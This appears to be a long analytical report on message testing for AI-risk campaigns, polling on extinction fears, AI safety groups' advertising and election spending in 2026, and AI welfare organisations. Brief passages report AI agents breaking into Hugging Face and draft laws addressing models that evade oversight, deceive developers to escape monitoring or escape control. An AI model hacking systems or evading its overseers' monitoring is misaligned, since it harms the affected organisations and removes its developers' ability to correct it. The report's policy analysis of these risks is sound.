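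Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children came next and did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people. People tended to reject the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

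Each theme has three messages, so one unpopular message can lower the theme's average a lot. The mental-health theme was pulled down by a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, while the other two messages averaged zero. The forced choice also can't show how many people would act, because respondents have to pick a best and a worst message from four even if all of them, or none, would move them to act.

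Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for parts of the public that campaigners could mobilise on AI. Another works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the fourth for a think tank. Before presenting their test, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public must be mobilised. Their employers and this starting position are reasons for caution about their hope that campaigns on jobs will lead to laws that also prevent catastrophes, which they say is not guaranteed. There is less reason to doubt the low score for existential risk, because the researchers worry about that risk themselves and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

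### Environmental harm in a British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a larger, preregistered experiment in March 2026. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. According to the lab's own summary in ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, the trial compared 11 arguments. Arguments about environmental harm produced the most willingness to act, and those about extinction the least.

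| Theme | American test (rank out of 6) | British trial (index of willingness to act) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | 1st | 58 |
| Children | 2nd | Not tested separately |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction or existential risk | 6th | 14 |

The British scores are an index, not percentages of people. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the other arguments against the most successful one. If so, the extinction argument produced about a seventh as much of whatever the index measures as the top argument did.

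Participants in the trial could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did, but that overall figure doesn't show which argument led them to sign. Differences between the groups would also have been hard to detect. If the lab divided people evenly and each read one argument, every group had about 315 members, and two groups' signing rates would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what people said they were willing to do, but much weaker evidence of what they did.

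In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund, the lab said it wanted to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, which might well welcome a result that favoured environmental messages. Registering the plans in advance limits how much such a preference could affect the result.

Brodeur and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for the environmental result in an online experiment. Reading about AI's environmental harms increased support for regulating AI by about the same amount whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. But the experiment measured opinions about policy, not willingness to campaign.

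The most successful British message was missing from the American test, and the American runner-up was missing from the British trial, so neither study compared children with the environment. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind in the British trial, perhaps because of the different country, the different competing messages or the forced choice. Extinction came last in both studies.

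### Does talk of extinction reduce other worries?

A message can be poor at recruiting people without doing any harm. The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits.

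The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. This is good evidence against the distraction argument as applied to the public. The argument could still hold for legislators or newspapers, where issues compete harder for attention. A few headlines in a survey may also have less effect than years of coverage.

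The result is compatible with the two message experiments. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and a headline can make someone more afraid of extinction without making them want to sign anything.

### Why worry about jobs seldom becomes protest

Job loss is the AI harm people mention most without prompting, according to ZNetwork, and 70% of Americans said in March that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). But in focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected job loss with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or to protect their own position.

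A bookkeeper worried about losing work to AI might take a course or look for a more secure job, and neither puts pressure on legislators. People also respond privately to other worries about AI. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of people in a British survey said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security.

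People who are willing to act also need an opportunity. A proposed data centre has an address, an owner and usually a public meeting on a known date. There is no such meeting when ten thousand firms each employ one bookkeeper fewer. The collective action problem that Mancur Olson described is also smaller in a local dispute, because a resident who turns up with forty neighbours can reasonably expect to make a difference.

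The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are the clearest case of large numbers of people acting, but they may be weak evidence of public concern about AI itself. Transcend's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* describes a poll in which Americans were more opposed to living near a data centre than near a nuclear power plant, which 53% opposed. Their most common reasons were environmental, such as water, energy and noise, along with the lack of community consent. Some of them would presumably vote against a warehouse that raised the same concerns.

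People can worry most about one AI risk but be more willing to act on another. In a Seismic Foundation survey of five countries in June 2025, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), but jobs scored much higher in the British trial. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research, and infers that warfare is most likely to start a protest movement. But environmental harm came top in the lab's own ranking of willingness to act, which is a reason to doubt that inference.

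The gap is wider still for extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, so most of the voters who prioritised AI must have had other reasons.

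These voters may be less careless than the title suggests. Someone can believe in a danger but see no useful way to act on it, or expect more urgent problems, such as the rent, to come first. Marching is also a lot to ask. In February 2026, around 300 people joined what *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the largest protest ever held solely about AI's risks. PauseAI shared the protest equally with Pull The Plug, which campaigns on existing harms.

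Winning people over and getting them to act may call for different messages. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes large British experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people on political questions. The AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions, on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament, by more than ten percentage points. The paper concludes that changing people's minds is a different challenge from mobilising those who already sympathise. However, participants were paid to engage with the AI, and a campaigner in the street can't count on that much attention.

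### Has fear of losing control fallen?

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. Some campaigners instead cite a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both claims draw on the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

The foundation did its fieldwork in June 2025, so the figure from two years earlier presumably comes from a different poll. Unless both polls asked the same question in the same countries, the fall could be due entirely to the change of poll. The 60% is similarly weak because it is a rough average of polls that asked different questions.

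Question wording can easily produce gaps this large. The table compares Jain's poll with three other polls on the end of humanity, from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

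| Source | Date (2026) | What Americans said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | March | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| The Express Tribune | September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

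Some of the difference may reflect events, because the two highest figures came after the summer's AI incidents. But saying that AI "could potentially" threaten survival is a much weaker claim than saying extinction is likely. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but is very improbable could honestly answer either way. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll, apparently the one in The Express Tribune, but people can see a moderate risk without being "terrified".

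Trends are easier to judge when the same pollster repeats a question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September 2026. Fear of extinction has therefore risen overall rather than collapsed, but it has hardly changed among conservatives.

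A partisan divide over AI's risks could become a problem for groups that need votes from both parties. In October 2025, the research site Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on Americans' overall concern about AI. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (September 2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The two surveys asked different questions, so the divide may have grown less than it appears.

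### Did the incidents of 2026 change the ranking?

Both message experiments came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August, in which liberals and conservatives used dials to record their reactions to a script about AI risk. The script's first version cited statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found these statements fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

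For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time. It admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. It doesn't give a sample size or say who paid for the research. These groups can suggest why extinction messages fail, but they can't measure how much better such messages now do.

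Trippenbach and colleagues suggested three reasons for the failure: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledged that they had not tested any of these on AI. The focus groups fit the last reason best. If people mainly avoided thinking about death, a more believable threat should have put them off further, and they should also have been reluctant to sign the petition on nuclear disarmament.

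In the first round of focus groups, people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocacy group may therefore be able to win support for safety tests or incident reports without first persuading anyone that AI could cause human extinction.

The newest polls show widespread alarm about AI but little sign that people worry more about extinction than about more familiar risks. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in September which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The poll also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were worried about jobs. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving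 too fast* (2026) reported concern about jobs in both parties and little confidence in either party to manage AI.

Worry about jobs was growing before these incidents. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) recorded a rise in late June, so the incidents can't explain all of the recent alarm.

None of these polls asked people to choose between causes to campaign on, and nobody appears to have repeated either message experiment since the summer. Extinction is probably still a weaker recruiting message than jobs, children or the environment, but by a smaller margin than the 2025 and early 2026 results suggest, particularly among liberals. A new experiment that counted petition signatures for each message would be cheap, since Social Change Lab budgeted about $13,000 to recruit participants for its planned studies in both countries.

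Concern about the welfare of AI systems is lower still. When Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 possible problems with AI, the suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin.

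## Have AI safety groups changed their campaigns to fit?

If voters respond better to warnings about jobs and children than to warnings about extinction, a group that needs their support has a reason to change what it talks about. The clearest recent example of a safety group campaigning on familiar harms is a pair of advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran in Massachusetts in June 2026. They attacked Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, over a federal AI bill she was writing with the Republican Jay Obernolte.

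### What the Trahan draft traded

Trahan and Obernolte published their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Much of it addressed the dangers that worry AI safety groups most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defined catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It would have required large developers to explain how they managed such risks inside the company, including the risk of a model getting round human oversight.

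The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the main duties. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and hire government-licensed auditors to check it. They would have had 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives in imminent danger. Breaking these rules could have cost them up to $1 million a day.

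In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how people and companies use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* concludes that preemption would probably have most affected laws in California and New York and a bill awaiting signature in Illinois. All three dealt with the same catastrophic risks as the draft.

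The draft federal rules closely followed these state ones, but were stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Only the draft set up a system for licensing auditors, and it could count an incident as serious even if nobody had come to harm. But New York and Illinois gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, and the state definitions covered a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the draft's definition left out. A group that cared only about catastrophic risk could reasonably have accepted the trade to get national rules, or refused it because it would have had to wait three years to pass a tougher state law.

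### The advertisements

ARI's two advertisements were about other harms. *Keller on states’ rights and a bizarre AI battle*, a hostile MASSterList column, describes both. One showed footage of 1960s civil-rights demonstrations, then warned that "AI oligarchs" wanted to undo those rights and that Trahan was "taking their side". The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines linking chatbots to a suicide and a school shooting, then asked viewers to call Trahan. ARI paid a six-figure sum to show them.

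The draft would still have let states regulate most of these harms. A state could have punished an employer whose software discriminated, or restricted the chatbots that companies offer to children. The advertisements had some basis, though. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, many state laws don't clearly separate development from use, and the draft might have blocked a chatbot law that required changes to a model's training.

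Leicht criticised ARI's campaign for ignoring the draft's safety provisions, but the dates weaken that criticism. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* announced the advertisements on a Monday, three days before the draft was published. ARI knew that Trahan was working on preemption, but it could not yet weigh the final safety rules against it. After the draft was published, MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* kept the same message, again concentrating on children, artists and civil rights.

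### Do allies bind the safety groups?

Leicht blames the alliance of establishment Democrats and right-wing populists that ARI and others built in 2025 to defeat a ten-year ban on state AI laws. He thinks such a coalition is very good at blocking bills but agrees on little else, so safety groups cannot easily get it to support a compromise. He concedes that building the alliance was not unreasonable, and that the Trahan draft was probably never going to pass anyway.

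ARI gives a different reason for its position. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that the draft would turn the states' minimum standard into a maximum. He said state legislators had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress failed to act, and needed to stay free to respond to new harms. He also described the advertisements as an attempt to mobilise a broad coalition.

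ARI already held this position in 2025, when it joined Common Sense Media in opposing the ten-year ban, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* quotes Carson as saying that the ban could destroy transparency requirements, rules for young people online, and protections for artists. ARI gave almost the same list a year later. The Trahan campaign therefore shows a safety group campaigning on harms the public cares about, but not that the group changed its agenda to do so.

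Groups with a different message also rejected the trade. The Alliance for Secure AI talks openly about loss of control, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft for addressing it. He still opposed preemption because the draft would do too little to justify it, and pointed to what states had already done for children and consumers. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* reports that legislators from 42 states also objected. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' own AI commission found the draft inadequate.

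Given so many objections from different directions, ARI would probably have opposed the draft even without its allies. This does not refute Leicht, because a group that privately wanted to negotiate might have acted the same way, keeping quiet for fear of losing the unions and child-safety groups. A better test would be a bill that satisfied specialists in catastrophic risk, preempted state laws, and offered nothing on children. Leicht's reading is plausible because the Trahan draft came fairly close to this.

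The advertisements may also have been a tactical mistake. Trahan had called the 2025 ban "morally bankrupt", and by June she was supporting transparency rules for leading AI companies that, according to MASSterList, Carson had helped to develop. In a *Boston Globe* article, Carson granted that the draft spared many state laws and that Trahan was right to want federal standards. The advertisements mentioned none of this. A group that attracts signatures this way can antagonise a legislator whose vote it will need for its safety demands.

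### Election advertisements that left out AI

Public First Action's election committees strayed further from the subject of AI than ARI did. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 midterms, and found that the AI networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. In Texas, one Public First committee promoted the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another the Democrat Colin Allred. The network's advertisements could support or criticise President Trump, depending on their audience.

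Its opponent, Leading the Future, did the same. It called one candidate a "MAGA warrior" in Texas and praised another in Utah for fighting MAGA. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that the committees also chose names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, that didn't reveal their interest in AI. A news story carried by ArcaMax says both networks avoided mentioning AI, except in a Democratic primary in Manhattan.

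The committees' advertisements used whatever party loyalties worked in each district, which doesn't quite fit the theory of public pressure. If safety groups were following the public's worries about AI, the advertisements should have been about children or jobs. Using party loyalties makes sense for a committee that wants a friendly legislator more than an informed public, because the winning candidate knows who helped, whatever the voters were thinking about. The committee can run advertisements unrelated to its demand without changing the demand.

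But an election won this way doesn't give anyone a mandate to regulate AI. Public First Action seems to have recognised that it also needs to persuade people. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on the group's attempt to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans, which the group can hardly do without mentioning AI.

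Some politicians were less cautious than the committees. In late October, Democrats bought $4 million of advertising to test whether anxiety about AI would move voters in four swing districts, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026).

### What the midterm results can show

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

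The table shows some races in which the networks or Guardrails Alliance took a side. The figures come from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for the Republican (White counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money) | Republican lost |
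| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Republican lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican, in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Republican lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican won |

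The Republican lost four of the five general elections, regardless of which side had spent money on the race. Public First could count Colorado as a success and Alabama as a failure, but a national swing to the Democrats would explain both. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres helped the Democrats win Congress. That may be true, but a voter who disliked both the Republicans and the local data centre had two reasons to vote the same way.

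Win rates are even less informative. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that committees can raise their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The main cryptocurrency network boasted of a win rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

A better test of AI spending would compare districts that forecasters had rated equally close before the spending began. The test would still be imperfect, because committees choose races for reasons forecasters may not know about. Judging by Sledge's 5% figure, there would also be few districts to compare.

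Public First's candidate, Bores, lost an expensive primary to Micah Lasher, who made similar demands on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the same state AI safety law as Bores and also campaigned on the issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he supports a moratorium on building data centres too. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin is not a neutral source, but if he is right, the attack helped Bores more than most of his allies' spending could have.

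Bores had also shown that an AI safety campaign can attract money without first becoming popular. Hashim's *The AI midterms have already begun* recounts that Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, apparently more than any previous House candidate had raised so quickly. Many readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, said they had given the legal maximum. This fits McCarthy and Zald's point that a narrow cause with loyal backers can do better than a popular one, at least at raising funds.

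Leicht thinks the contest has had a worse effect on politicians than on voters. He says congressional leaders have been encouraging members to take no position on AI, because any race where the money is spent becomes a race about AI. If so, leaving AI out of the advertisements did not keep it out of the campaign, since journalists raised it anyway.

### Child safety as a route to wider rules

Protecting children from chatbots is popular with both parties, and even the two rival networks broadly agree on it, according to a CNBC story on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A group that campaigns on child safety may still be pursuing its original goal if the resulting laws also reduce other risks. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* made this argument in late 2025, shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on children and chatbots.

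The argument depends on what kind of law results. The original version of the California bill would have required safety audits of developers' products. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compared this to crash-testing a child's car seat before it goes on sale. Once companies have to let auditors test a model for one danger, legislators can add others, such as whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, similarly preferred rules on product design, because these can cover harms nobody has thought of yet.

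A ban on selling emotionally manipulative chatbots to teenagers might work well for teenagers, but it would create no auditors and give nobody access to unreleased models. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, was glad that legislators cared about children but feared "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways", with gaps between them. He wanted federal rules on transparency and auditing, with risks to children as one part.

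Events since then have mostly supported Brundage's worry. In September 2026, Newsom signed into law limits on teenagers' interactions with chatbots, the kind of specific restriction that helps least with other risks. The two causes came into conflict over the federal Trahan draft. It provided for licensed auditors, roughly what Brundage had asked for, but their audits covered catastrophic risks and not children, and campaigns then used children's safety as a reason to oppose it.

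Transformer's argument could still prove right. As Weiss pointed out, public concern about children got politicians to discuss AI safety in the first place, and a later bill could combine both kinds of test. So far, though, child safety has helped safety groups defend state laws more than it has helped them get dangerous models tested.

### Who took up data centres?

Opposition to data centres is also popular, as local votes have shown, and candidates seem to have been keener to use it than the large safety groups. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Senate opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. AInauten's *Candidates Are Signing a Pact Promising Action on Data Centers* reports that more than 15 politicians signed an "AI Pact" that links data centres to AI safety. Judging by MASSterList's description, neither of ARI's advertisements used the issue.

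One signatory was Dan Osborn, an independent who ran for the Senate in Nebraska. Public First had spent $263,000 in the primary on the Republican who later beat him. It may have spent the money before Osborn signed, and according to White it gave nothing towards attacking him. But a network trying to benefit from anger about data centres would probably have been more interested in Osborn.

Other groups do put popular concerns first. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI elections voter guide* opens with children's toys, teenagers' use of chatbots, data centres and job losses. The group was known for criticising social media long before it worked on AI, so this emphasis is to be expected and doesn't mean it has moved away from warning about extinction.

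### Groups that moved towards extinction

ControlAI, a British campaign group, moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 it campaigned for a ban on deepfakes, an easy subject for a campaign because they have identifiable victims and hardly any defenders. It then turned to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which it describes as a threat to human survival. By December 2025 it reported that more than 100 UK parliamentarians supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

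That is about 7% of the members of both Houses. Signing a statement is much easier than voting against one's party, and members of the House of Lords never face voters. Even so, a group that had based its message on the results of the British trial would have talked about water and electricity. ControlAI could ignore those results partly because it briefed legislators directly. A politician who spends half an hour with a specialist may react differently from someone reading a paragraph in an online survey.

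ControlAI's history resembles the plan in the earlier worked example, in which a group starts with a popular issue and then uses what it has gained to campaign on a more important one. It is hard to tell from outside whether the deepfakes campaign supplied the contacts and credibility for the later campaign on superintelligence. The group also has wealthy backers, including Jaan Tallinn, so it might have been able to start with superintelligence.

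The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history on technical research into making advanced AI safe. In early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication first, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now wants an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, put their message in the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

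MIRI thus began to seek public attention without making its message more agreeable. Large earlier gifts had left it with enough reserves to go about six years without a public fundraising drive, which helps explain how it could do this. Most groups would run out of money long before they could find out whether the public would be persuaded. ControlAI and MIRI therefore show that a safety group can campaign on extinction, but they are a poor guide to what a group without patient donors would do.

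PauseAI US is a harder test because it has so little money, but it has also kept its call for a treaty to ban superintelligence.

### Loss of control reaches politicians

Politicians had begun to take up loss of control before the hacking incidents of summer 2026, as the Trahan draft shows, but the incidents made the danger easier to describe. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to colleagues about the break-in at Hugging Face, saying Congress needed "serious discussions". House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with the power to compel evidence, in case they won the chamber. They have now won it, but members of existing committees may not want to share their authority. Anthropic's draft bill in October also covered a model's escape from its developer's control.

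Some evidence suggests that politicians in conservative places can survive taking such positions. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won election to the state Senate after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Encode. Utah elects many Republicans, so his win shows only that defying the White House on AI didn't keep him from office, not that voters rewarded him for it.

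These examples complicate the claim that the public pulls safety groups away from warning about extinction. A group can keep its original message and wait for events to make it more believable. By the summer of 2026 the wait had turned out to be short, but nobody at MIRI or ControlAI could have known that in 2024.

### Which layers moved?

| Group | Message | Demand | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
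| ARI | Children, artists and civil rights in both 2025 and 2026 | Opposed preemption in both years | Paid for advertisements against a legislator who shared some of its aims |
| Public First network | Often party themes instead of AI in elections | Stronger safeguards throughout | Tens of millions of dollars in new political money |
| ControlAI | From deepfakes to superintelligence | From a ban on deepfakes to binding rules on the most powerful AI | Followed the change of message, as far as outsiders can tell |
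| MIRI | More public and no milder | An international halt | From technical research towards policy and communication |

Messages vary most, and not always in the direction the critics expect. The messages of Public First's election committees moved furthest from AI risk, while ControlAI's moved towards it. ARI's message best fits the charge of following public opinion, but ARI has promised to work on present harms as well as emerging ones, and it was already campaigning on them in 2025.

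The field's spending has changed a great deal, mainly because Public First brought in election money, which safety groups had never had before. This money did not obviously come at the expense of research funding, since Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical work were growing rapidly at the same time. The drain on staff and political goodwill is more worrying, because new donations can't replace these as quickly.

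The groups' demands have changed less than other parts of their campaigns. None of these groups dropped a demand about catastrophic risk for a more popular one, and ControlAI and MIRI now ask for more than they used to. If popular allies have changed what safety groups ask for, the effect is more likely to appear in the compromises the groups refuse. The only documented possible example is the Trahan draft, which ARI rejected, but ARI had its own reasons for doing so.

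## What pulls on organisations that work on AI welfare?

AI safety groups can campaign on jobs or children, but AI welfare organisations have no subject as popular, because the public worries less about the suffering of AI systems than about other problems with AI. Welfare organisations rely on a few donors who already care about AI suffering, and some also rely on AI companies for access to new models. The members of the public most likely to support them are people who have become attached to a chatbot, but those people may not want what the organisations want.

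### Research bodies that urge caution

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the field's position. It argues that some AI systems might realistically matter morally in the near future, and that, given this uncertainty, people could err by either harming systems that matter or caring for systems that don't. Robert Long runs Eleos AI Research, and Jeff Sebo directs a research centre at New York University (NYU).

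Eleos is very small. According to the data site Siviq, its tax filing for 2024, its first year, shows income of $762,250 and spending of $299,995, with no lobbying and no spending on fundraising. Built In LA's company profile, *Eleos AI Research*, lists four employees. Eleos's *Research priorities for AI welfare* lists five priorities: finding measures that would help AI systems if they have interests, working out how humans and AI systems could cooperate, using AI to speed up the research, designing standard welfare tests, and communicating credibly.

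The last of these is the closest to advocacy. Eleos AI Research thinks it may be more important to build credibility for the idea that AI systems have a reasonable chance of mattering morally than to work out how large that chance is. That gives it a stake in one answer. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness is a property of living things, not of computation. If Seth persuaded everyone, Eleos would lose most of its purpose, much as the March of Dimes did after the polio vaccine. So Eleos has a reason to keep the question open, though it will probably stay open for years whatever Eleos does.

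Sebo's centre, the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, is better protected from donors' changing priorities. It started as a programme in 2022 and became a permanent centre in 2024 with a $6 million endowment. Spending 4% of that a year would provide $240,000, enough for a few salaries even if donors lost interest in AI welfare. Its *Research Agenda* focuses on invertebrates and AI systems, neither of which attracts much public sympathy.

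The Sentience Institute, a small American research group, has changed its agenda the most. It began by studying animal farming, but by 2023 most of its research was on digital minds, according to Wikipedia's *Sentience Institute*. It still runs a survey on animals and food. Pauketat (2026) thanks the institute's donors in *2025 End of Year Summary* but does not name them.

The institute first ran its survey on AI and sentience in 2021, the year before ChatGPT made chatbots famous, which suggests that it was not chasing publicity. Donor influence is harder to rule out, because some wealthy donors to animal causes were already worried about AI. No public record shows whether they encouraged the change.

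### Groups that already campaign

Tony Rost, a former technology executive, started the Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network (SAPAN) in late 2023, after finding that almost nobody was preparing laws on AI welfare. SAPAN drafts model legislation and ranks 30 governments on how ready they are. Sebo is one of its advisers.

SAPAN does not claim that current AI systems are sentient. Rost argues that people have repeatedly failed to recognise suffering in infants, animals and whole human populations, so waiting for certainty means acting too late. Rost's examples leave out mistakes in the other direction, such as when people in the 1960s confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements back into questions.

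Rost (2026) makes a similar case for precaution in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, written under the name of another organisation, the Harder Problem Project. The paper cites an assessment, based on six leading theories of consciousness, that found no current AI system to be a strong candidate for consciousness. Rost is therefore asking legislators to prepare for beings that may not exist yet, a request that is unlikely to attract much publicity.

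The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) makes much bolder claims. Its founder, the Texas businessman Michael Samadi, got the idea from conversations with ChatGPT running OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he called the chatbot Maya and "darling". UFAIR lists Maya as a co-founder and, according to Futurism's *Everybody Hurts*, claimed to have three human and seven AI members. In a press release, UFAIR (2025) issued a "Public Rights Notice" and said that its work covered more than 15 countries.

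Outsiders can describe the incentives these organisations face but can hardly test their effects, because there is very little evidence about whether money or attention has changed what any of them work on. None of them has released anything like the NAACP minutes that Francis read. Eleos's filing withholds its donors' names, as US law allows. *United Foundation for AI Rights*, UFAIR's entry in Stanford's CodeX TechIndex, leaves even the total funding blank.

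### A large donor leaves and comes back

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, announced that it was leaving a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants and that it no longer planned to enter new ones. It didn't name the areas, but in *An update from Good Ventures*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving gave the example of research on whether digital minds could be moral patients, which his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not plan to fund.

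Good Ventures decided not to expand into digital minds, rather than closing an existing programme. The decision may still have cost the field money. Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. In a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a staff member thought the group had also lost significant funding for digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative.

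Moskovitz explained the decision in comments under Berger's post, saying that money was less scarce than "energy, attention, stress, political influence". He first suggested that work on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, but withdrew the remark because readers had misunderstood it. He later wrote that he did care morally about digital minds and hoped a different funder would support work on them.

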